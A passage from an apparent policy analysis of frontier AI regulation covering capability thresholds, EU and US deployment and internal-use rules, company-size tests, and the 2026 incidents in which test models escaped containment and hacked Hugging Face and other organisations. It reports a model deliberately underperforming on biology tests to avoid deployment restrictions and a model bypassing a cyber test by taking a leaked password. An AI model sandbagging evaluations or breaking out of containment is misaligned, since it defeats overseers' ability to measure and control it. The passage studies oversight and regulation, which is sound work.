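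Safety training can also make a model score below its actual ability. On one biology test, an earlier OpenAI model refused or gave deliberately limited answers 30% of the time. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This correction is sensible, but an outsider with only the raw scores would not know to make it.

Some models also appear to recognise that a test has consequences. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did worse on purpose on biology or chemistry questions (known as sandbagging). In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's policy is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound, but both require the developer to notice the sandbagging first.

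The opposite problem arises when a model succeeds in a way the testers didn't intend. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to exploit a flaw in encryption, but it found the password in a stream of system logs instead. OpenAI patched the leak and ran the scenario again. That makes the test a cleaner measure of skill with encryption, but a real attacker would also use a password found in the logs.

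### Three decision rules

When the evidence is this uncertain, coverage depends on how much of it a rule demands. Companies have used at least three.

| Rule: treat the threshold as crossed when | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The capability has been shown | OpenAI's Critical designation of Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards may come after the danger |
| The capability cannot be ruled out | Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, May 2025; OpenAI's High designation, February 2026 | Covers some models that lack the capability |
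| The capability is expected | Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Depends on the company's own forecast |

OpenAI designated Astra, its next flagship model, in stages. In August it announced that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to prepare a new version of its policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that after more evaluations it believed the model met the threshold. The company therefore took some precautions when it only suspected that the model was Critical, but waited for more evaluations before applying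 the formal label. It was also rewriting the policy while deciding whether the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. SB 53 permits this if the developer publishes and justifies the change.

Anthropic applied the more cautious rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It therefore activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. In one trial in the model's system card, people drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. This result is worrying, but producing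 a working weapon is much harder than writing a plan, and no affordable test would have shown whether the model could help someone do it.

The choice between these two rules can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, M the cost of wrongly treating it as safe, and F the cost of imposing safeguards for nothing. Safeguards are worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

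If missing a dangerous capability would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, safeguards are justified once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 5%. If a miss would do only three times as much harm, the threshold is 25%. This helps to explain why OpenAI might act on mere possibility at the High level, where the result is monitoring and restricted access, but want more evidence at the Critical level, where its policy requires a halt. However, a miss at the Critical level would also do much more harm, so the comparison does not clearly favour waiting. The developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm and the public most of the harm from a miss, so a company that weighs only its own losses will ask for too much proof.

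As models improve, the cautious rule will cover nearly all the leading ones. A poor result on OpenAI's tests can rule out High cyber capability, but the company acknowledges that doing well on all of them does not establish it. Once every new model does well, the tests no longer distinguish between them.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A rule that an expectation can trigger gives the earliest warning. The EU's notification duty is similar, since it begins when a provider learns that a model will cross 10^25. But a provider can support a compute forecast by showing a regulator its chip reservations,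 whereas a forecast of research progress rests mostly on internal data and judgement.

The evaluator METR had assessed the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. Five days before the filing, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. In a separate review, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. These findings don't prove that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in August, because a company can honestly misjudge its own pace, but they show how hard it is to determine when such a crossing happens. A regulator would have to establish what the company's leaders expected and when, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying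 it could speed up other developers.

### Who should run the test

The developer is the obvious candidate to run the tests. It can test versions of the model that do not refuse, run thousands of trials, and start before release. But it also has the most to lose from a positive result. Under OpenAI's policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group also settles doubts about whether the policy covers a model.

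Outside testers correct some of this bias. Without Irregular, Apollo and CAISI, readers of the system card would have known much less about the model's persistence and its failures. But OpenAI decides when a model warrants outside testing and whom to ask. In November 2026 it went further and had four organisations, including METR and Apollo, work inside the company. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work in a secure on-site environment under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should produce better evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision about a threshold.

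Government testers are independent and, in some cases, have classified knowledge of weapons. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. The obstacle is a shortage of staff, since the Commission's 36 evaluators could not test dozens of models to the depth that 50 million tokens of work implies.

A workable system would let developers run routine tests but require an independent assessor, chosen or approved by the regulator, to repeat any with results near a threshold. The assessor would have the same access and computing budget as the developer. The regulator should also set the rule for deciding whether a result crosses the threshold. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI alone chose between "not demonstrated" and "cannot be ruled out", and that choice mattered more than any score.

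A capability trigger would still be less predictable than a compute threshold. A company may learn only after training that its model needs safeguards the company has not built. A legislature could make the trigger more predictable by writing a score on a named test into the law, but it would also have to freeze the test, and developers have good reasons to keep changing theirs. For example, OpenAI added four harder scenarios to its Cyber Range test for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), but 10 of the 11 older ones (91%). A law covering models that score at least 85% would have applied to it under the old test but not under the new one.

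## Release, internal use and testing as triggers

Compute and capability tests determine which models a law covers, but the law also has to specify when the developer's duties begin. Many duties begin when the developer first lets someone else use the model, which is too late if the model does damage during testing. In summer 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating broke into other organisations' computers, and the EU now has to decide whether its law applied to those tests.

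### Placing on the market and deploying

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which AGORA reproduces, covers providers who place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever the providers are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, according to the definitions on Mishcon de Reya's site. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through an API, building it into a chatbot, and copying it onto a customer's own servers. The definition has no minimum number of users, so supplying a model to one customer is enough.

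The Commission also treats a developer as a model's provider if it supplies the model to a company outside the EU that builds it into a system sold in the EU. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use of the model in the EU. If the other company still sells its system there, that company becomes the model's provider, so a start-up that ignored the exclusion could take on all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

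The American laws use the word "deploy". Under the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Providing access does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the word in nearly the same way.

In Europe, almost all of a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market. In the United States, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and deployment mainly adds a duty to publish a report on the model. Whether a developer has released a model therefore matters much more in Europe.

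| Situation | EU AI Act | US state laws and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff use the model | Disputed; applies if the use is essential to serving customers or affects people's rights | Not deployed, but large developers must assess and report the risks of internal use |
| Selected partners get a preview | Applies if the developer supplies it commercially to anyone in the EU | Deployed, unless the partners mainly develop or evaluate the model |
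| The developer publishes the weights | Applies | Deployed |
| The developer tests the model's safety before release | Excluded, except for testing in real-world conditions | Not deployed, even if an outside evaluator runs the test |

### Previews and published weights

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, mostly so that they could find security flaws in their own software. This was a deployment under the American definition because the partners were using the model for their own work. It would not have been a deployment if Anthropic had asked them to look for flaws in the model instead. Many previews involve some of both, and because the developer writes the agreement with its partners, it has a good deal of control over how the "primary purpose" is described.

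The FRONTIER Act also has a rule that suits this kind of preview. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, it can delay the public report until it deploys the model without those obligations. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce by the day the confidential deployment begins.

The Mythos preview's status in Europe depends on who could use it and where. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by IAPP, promised that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after the EU had sought access for months, according to The Next Web. Regnier's remark suggests that the Commission thought the AI Act applied to Mythos, but Anthropic could have argued that it had not supplied the model on the Union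 market. Several partners were multinational companies, so the answer might have depended on whether their European staff used it. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, also treats handing over pre-production units for testing as occurring before market placement. That would help a developer only if its partners were testing the model rather than using it to secure their own products.

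Published weights are the easiest case to classify, since uploading them to a public site is both placing on the market and deployment. A company can withdraw a model from its API if a problem appears, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only as a service may therefore be the most important decision its developer makes. The FRONTIER Act may require a new report at that point. In Europe, a provider places a model on the market only once, so publishing the weights later does not count as a new placing, and the Commission relies instead on the provider's continuing duty to assess systemic risk.

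### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a provider places the model on the market or puts a system into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. These exclusions make sense because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities, finds them and decides not to release it has served the purpose of a safety law, and the law should not make such testing harder.

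The American exclusion for evaluation serves a similar purpose. A developer that deploys a model has to publish the results of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. If giving the model to those evaluators counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish this information before they had any results.

The European exclusion ends when the provider places the model on the market. Some duties then apply retroactively from the start of pretraining, because they cover the model's whole life. A provider's duties during development are less clear. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the AI Office had promised to explain them, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

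The duty to notify the European Commission before training is especially hard to reconcile with an exclusion for development. They could be reconciled through the wording of the Commission's FAQ, which refers to notifying it of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". On that wording, a developer that plans to keep a model in-house need not notify the Commission unless it later decides to sell the model. But a regulator would have trouble checking what a company intends to do with a model in a year's time.

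The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A hospital trial of software that ranks emergency patients would meet this definition. MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how the rule applies to accidents in which a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

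A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Unlike the exclusion for testing, it still applies after the company starts using them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) asks whether the exemption would cover a model used to help build the next model. The Act does not define scientific research, but a recital contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. For guidance, the paper looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a production process.

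By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that improves the training pipeline for a commercial product. This result is sensible, but the analogy is not strong. Pistillo acknowledges that the EU's data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. The word "sole" is a better argument for this result, because leading developers rarely build a general-purpose model only for scientific research.

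### Models that only staff use

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. During such periods, few people have access to the model, and most of them are trusted, but the model may have wide permissions on the company's network and may be used to help train its successor.

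The AI Act handles internal use badly because it treats systems and models differently. A company can put a system into service for its own use, and the Act then applies to the system. For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, which seems to mean supplying them to someone else. The most detailed guidance is in *Recital 97*, but three of its sentences are hard to reconcile. The first treats a provider's model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The second says that the duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for serving third parties and do not affect people's rights. But the third says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

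Pistillo relies mainly on the sentence about building a model into a system. Staff need an interface and tools to use a model, so nearly every frontier model in internal use is already part of a system. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the result as a rule: the Act does not apply before deployment, but applies once a company deploys a model inside a system, even if only its own staff use it.

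That argument goes too far for ordinary general-purpose models, because if every internal system counted, the exemption for purely internal processes would exempt almost nothing. It is much stronger for systemic-risk models, because the word "always" directly follows the internal exemption and seems meant to limit it. A developer could answer that "relevant obligations" means only those that begin at market placement, and that a recital cannot override the Act's articles. Pistillo cites several Court of Justice rulings for the second point, in connection with another recital. For the argument to succeed, a court would therefore have to accept that internal use can count as market placement under Article 2 itself, and use the recital only to help interpret the phrase.

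Coverage also depends on where employees use the system. A developer whose employees use it in Dublin can hardly deny that it put the system into service in the Union. If only employees in San Francisco use it, the argument that the model is covered because the developer built it into a system mostly fails. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but it has no equivalent rule for models.

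The Commission's guidelines are firmer about internal use that serves customers. They count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that decides which customers' accounts to suspend would meet both tests. The hidden teacher model that Pistillo and Villalobos described, which a company never releases but uses to train the smaller model it sells, arguably counts too, because the smaller model would not exist without it. An unreleased model that writes code for a public chatbot is harder to classify, since human programmers could have written the same code more slowly.

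### The American duty to report on internal use

The American laws avoid most of this argument because they explicitly cover internal use. Under SB 53, as Apollo Research notes, a large frontier developer's framework must cover how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. The bill would also require the largest developers' outside assessors to examine internal use as well as released models.

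Quarterly summaries are confidential and give only limited warning. Suppose a developer uses each new model internally for two months before release and sends a summary every three months. If new models arrive at random times, about one in three will go through its whole internal period between two summaries, and the state will first read about the risks from its internal use after the public has the model.

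The summaries are also limited to catastrophic risk. A developer could sincerely believe that its test environment leaked but that no leak would cause a catastrophe. The incident rules might not fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control over a frontier model, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack appears to have hurt nobody.

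Still, one clear advantage of the American approach is that a regulator can ask for a large developer's risk assessment without first establishing whether the company has released a frontier model, because the company's duties also cover frontier models in internal use.

### The 2026 incidents and the EU inquiries

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web reports that two models took part and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

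Both companies informed the European Commission before their public disclosures, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. By 7 September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to MLex, which called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

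The inquiry became more specific in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said its requests for information concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

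The Commission asked for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

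### Exempt research or a failed risk assessment

The companies have a straightforward defence that they were testing models for hacking ability, which is the kind of work Article 2(8) excludes. Nobody supplied a model to Hugging Face in the course of a commercial activity, so the escape did not place anything on the market. The tests also did not count as testing in real-world conditions, because OpenAI and Anthropic both meant them to stay inside a closed environment. On this view, the attacks did not break the AI Act, though they may have broken other laws.

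Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption were that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. These are good reasons to change the law, but they do not show that its present wording covers an accident in a test.

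The Commission told MLex that internal use such as this testing "might" constitute market placement, and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. Treating internal use as market placement is the weaker of the Commission's two possible arguments. The Commission would probably have to argue that the tests are essential to providing a product, because a responsible company would not sell a model without them. But the same is true of nearly all testing, so the exclusion would then cover very little.

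Bloomberg's sources also described the other argument, that the companies failed to assess risk properly. This argument concerns the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission's FAQ says may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. Article 2(8) does not exclude tests of a model that is already on the market, because they do not come "prior to" market placement.

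The answer then depends on which models OpenAI was testing. MLex describes the models as unreleased, while The Next Web identifies one of the two as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. Both accounts could be right if only one model was unreleased, or if OpenAI was testing a version of Sol that customers did not have. In the second case, the Commission could rely on its rule that a model still counts as the same model after its provider changes it, though the Court of Justice might not accept that rule.

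| Model under test when the incident happened | Defence that the test was exempt | The Commission's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| A version already available in the EU | Weak | The test came after market placement, so the duty to manage risk applied |
| An unreleased update of an available model | Arguable | The update belongs to a model that was already on the market |
| A new model that staff in the EU were already using for other work | Uncertain | Internal use had already placed the model on the market |
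| A new model that existed only in tests | Strong | Released models from the same company may have had the same weaknesses |

The last row concerns model families. The guidelines require a risk assessment for each model and give a family no separate legal standing. A failure with a new model would therefore be only indirect evidence about an older model in the same family. The Commission would have to show that the older model could have escaped in a similar way, or that the provider relied on the same faulty containment for both. The guidelines do allow providers to develop some safety measures once and apply them to all their models, so one bad procedure could count as a failure in several risk assessments.

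An escape does not prove that an assessment was inadequate, because a careful company can still have an accident. The documents written before the tests are important because they would show whether the company had considered that a model instructed to hack might attack something outside the test, how it had checked that the environment was closed, and whether anyone was watching. A simple check of the network connection might have found Anthropic's misconfiguration, so it may be harder to excuse than the unknown software flaw in OpenAI's case.

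Timing could limit what the Commission can punish, because its enforcement powers began only after both companies' first disclosures. For the year before those powers began, it had promised to treat companies that followed its code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that a company did not correct once it knew about the escape. Answers to the November questions about changed practices would help to show whether a failure had continued.

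The Commission also has to connect the incidents to Europe, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its effect on the Union market. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. In early September, MLex reported another incident involving OpenAI's models, this time targeting a German website. If that attack took place after 2 August and involved a model that Europeans could already use, it would be an easier case for the Commission than the one that started the inquiry.

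Even a company with a good claim that the research exclusion covers its tests takes a risk if it withholds records that would show which model it was testing. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers can itself lead to a fine.

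## Company-size tests and how firms respond to thresholds

In the United States, a company can train a model well above the compute threshold and still avoid most of the duties, because legislators reserved the heaviest ones for large companies. Each law therefore has a second test, for company size. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that pass both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

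### Revenue and spending

| Law | Category | Revenue, including affiliates | AI development spending, including affiliates | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Large | Over $500 million | No test | Preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months |

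The California test counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI, according to the blog post *More on SB 53*. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. According to the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its report on a new model needs only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and no risk assessment. It doesn't need to have a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It must still report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

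New York has little means of enforcing even those remaining duties, because the civil penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists only failures by a "large frontier developer." The FRONTIER Act's main penalty clause covers frontier developers of any size.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, tested company size by revenue alone. A company would have counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million in the previous year, so a laboratory with no sales would have had no duties, however large its models were. The July bill dropped that condition and added the spending tests, but kept a revenue floor for the two higher tiers.

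New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer by how much it had spent on computing. The amendment that removed the distillation clause also replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

The measurement periods matter for fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in March, California treats it as large only from 1 January 2028. The federal bill would check the totals on the first day of every month, so the delay would be a few weeks. But because it would count only past spending, a new company that spends $80 million a month on AI would not reach $1 billion until its thirteenth month, by which time it could have trained several large models.

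The bill counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It leaves out the cost of answering customers' questions, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for its public service has to divide the cost of the chips between the two. If it buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses 60% of their time for training, $900 million counts. At 70%, $1.05 billion counts, which puts the company over the threshold. Spending on security and evaluation also moves a developer closer to the threshold, whereas the European Commission's compute count leaves evaluation out. The effect is probably small, because most developers spend far more on training.

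### Four companies

Suppose each of four companies has trained a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations. All four are frontier developers, but they may not all be large.

| Company | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales that has spent $2 billion on AI | Not large, unless a big investor controls it | Not large, unless interest counts as revenue |
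| Subsidiary with no sales, in a group with $80 billion in yearly revenue and $15 billion of AI spending | Large | Probably very large, despite a flaw in the wording |
| Joint venture of three equal partners, with no sales | Probably not large in California, arguable in New York | Probably not large |
| Foreign developer of open weights with $600 million in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion of AI spending | Large, but hard to penalize | Disputed |

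The first company resembles Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Dina reported in July that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in the laboratory, which had no product and planned to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). The laboratory has raised $7 billion and may be about to launch something, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

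Such a laboratory is the worst case for a revenue test. If it releases nothing, it never has to publish a report on a model. Because it isn't large, it also doesn't have to tell California about the risks of internal use, even though it uses its models only internally. A company that meant to build the most capable model in the world before selling anything could do so with no duties except to report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

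Two details could change the result. The first is whether investors count as affiliates. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that a developer's major investors may count, and an investor such as Nvidia has revenue far above $500 million. But an affiliate has to control the developer, be controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Although none of the three texts defines control, a minority shareholder doesn't normally have it, so Steptoe's reading seems right only for an investor with unusual powers, such as the right to appoint most of the board.

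The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether interest counts. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank at 4% earns $200 million a year in interest, enough to reach the $50 million floor in three months. If interest counts, the floor exempts hardly any laboratory that can afford to spend $1 billion. Otherwise, it exempts laboratories that spend heavily but have little other revenue, which the spending test seems designed to reach.

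In California and New York, a developer's parent company counts as an affiliate because the definition includes any company that controls the developer "directly or indirectly". The US House bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or shares a controller that way. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns the developer outright, so the parent's finances wouldn't count toward the size test. A court would probably reject that reading because the result would be absurd, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

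The joint venture is harder to classify. If three technology companies each own a third, and none can direct it alone, it may have no affiliates. It has no revenue of its own, so it doesn't count as large, even though its owners might have hundreds of billions between them. New York's definition of a person includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the three partners together are one developer and that their revenues should be added up. California's definitions section has no such language. If the partners brought in a university, New York's exemption for academic research would cover only the university.

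The foreign developer has published its weights, which counts as deployment. New York's act covers models that operate even partly in the state, so one New Yorker running a downloaded copy may be enough for the act to apply. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, according to Morrison Foerster. With $600 million in revenue, the developer counts as large under both states' laws, but a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets.

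The federal bill counts only money spent "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese developer that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centres could argue that most of its $1.5 billion in spending doesn't count. Congress probably wouldn't want that result, given its complaints about Chinese distillation.

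### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes much further and proposes making the company the main basis for coverage. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The paper offers the figure only as an illustration.

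Their case starts from the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but its stronger part concerns risks that don't belong to any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes training much cheaper, fail to vet a new employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was meant to prevent both. Duties attached to particular models don't cover these failures. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a capable agent has no secret information about biological weapons, but a weaker model in the same company does.

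They compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system looks more like the financial product, since it needs constant monitoring against new attacks.

A company test also avoids many of the boundary problems of model tests. A covered developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it had found, whether in a new model, an old one with better tools or a group of models working together. Nobody would then need to decide when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A spending trigger avoids this because the company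 is covered whatever it finds.

Companies might divide their spending among several legal entities to stay under a threshold. However, courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would be easy to notice. This argument is persuasive for the leading firms, but less so for a joint venture with real commercial reasons to exist.

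The second objection is that the test misses dangerous models made by smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers won't be enough if such abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest. The gap may already be significant. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million, so a company could complete four in a year for $840 million and spend another $160 million on everything else before reaching their $1 billion line. As training gets cheaper, a fixed spending test will miss more capable models each year, just as a fixed compute threshold does.

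Their definition also brings back some of the vagueness they want to avoid, because research counts only if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to typical human cognition. A company that spends $3 billion on AI, mostly for self-driving cars and advertising, would have to decide how much of that qualifies. An accountant can still check that decision afterward, and a company's spending changes less abruptly than its training methods.

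The present laws use compute thresholds, but they partly resemble this proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible intermediate step, a hybrid in which a company comes under the law because of a model but has duties that cover its wider activities. SB 53 already does some of this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover cybersecurity and internal governance.

### Evidence from other thresholds

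Economists have measured how firms respond to legal size thresholds in other fields. In France, many labour rules, including those on works councils and profit-sharing, take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. From the size of that gap, the paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the country 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

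Part of the clustering may come from how firms report their headcount. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, economists at the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the clustering was much weaker in social security records than in the tax returns that firms filled in themselves. Some firms had apparently adjusted the headcount they reported more than the number of people they employed.

American banks face similar limits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties above $50 billion. For banks above the lower threshold, a cap on debit-card fees roughly halved the average fee per transaction, to about 24 cents. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the two thresholds slowed their growth after the law passed. Alvero, Ando and Xiao later used the clustering of banks below the thresholds to estimate what the rules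 cost. Their estimates were substantial, but lower than the banks had claimed. Other banks merged to cross a threshold by a wide margin, since a larger bank can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more business.

Given these findings, AI developers will probably respond to thresholds, but not necessarily to the revenue threshold. A French firm with 49 employees may be content to stay that size for years, but an AI company whose revenue is tripling would have to give up $700 million in sales to stay at $500 million instead of reaching $1.2 billion, which is far more than any safety framework costs. Clustering is more plausible just below the compute threshold, because a developer can decide in advance how much compute to use and a slightly smaller model may sell just as well.

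### What AI developers have done

The clearest response to thresholds so far has been lobbying over the definitions. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust the definitions. The Assembly's analysis that month described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, but also as carrying out the recommendations of the governor's working group, so it is uncertain how much of the change was due to lobbying.

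The higher threshold may have made little difference at the time to which companies were covered. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, only xAI and OpenAI were then known to meet both the compute test and the $100 million test. The loss of the power to adjust the definitions probably matters more, because it leaves changes to the legislature.

Some companies have also withheld models from a market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty. This is evidence that European law affects releases, but not that the compute threshold does. The dispute was mainly about data protection. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe that month, although its training compute was nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. The multimodal models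 it withheld that autumn were probably below the threshold.

Developers began to be more secretive about compute before the thresholds existed. OpenAI left the training compute out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023, seven months before President Biden's executive order, and gave competition and safety as its reasons. Thresholds may have added a legal motive since then, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of the commercial motive.

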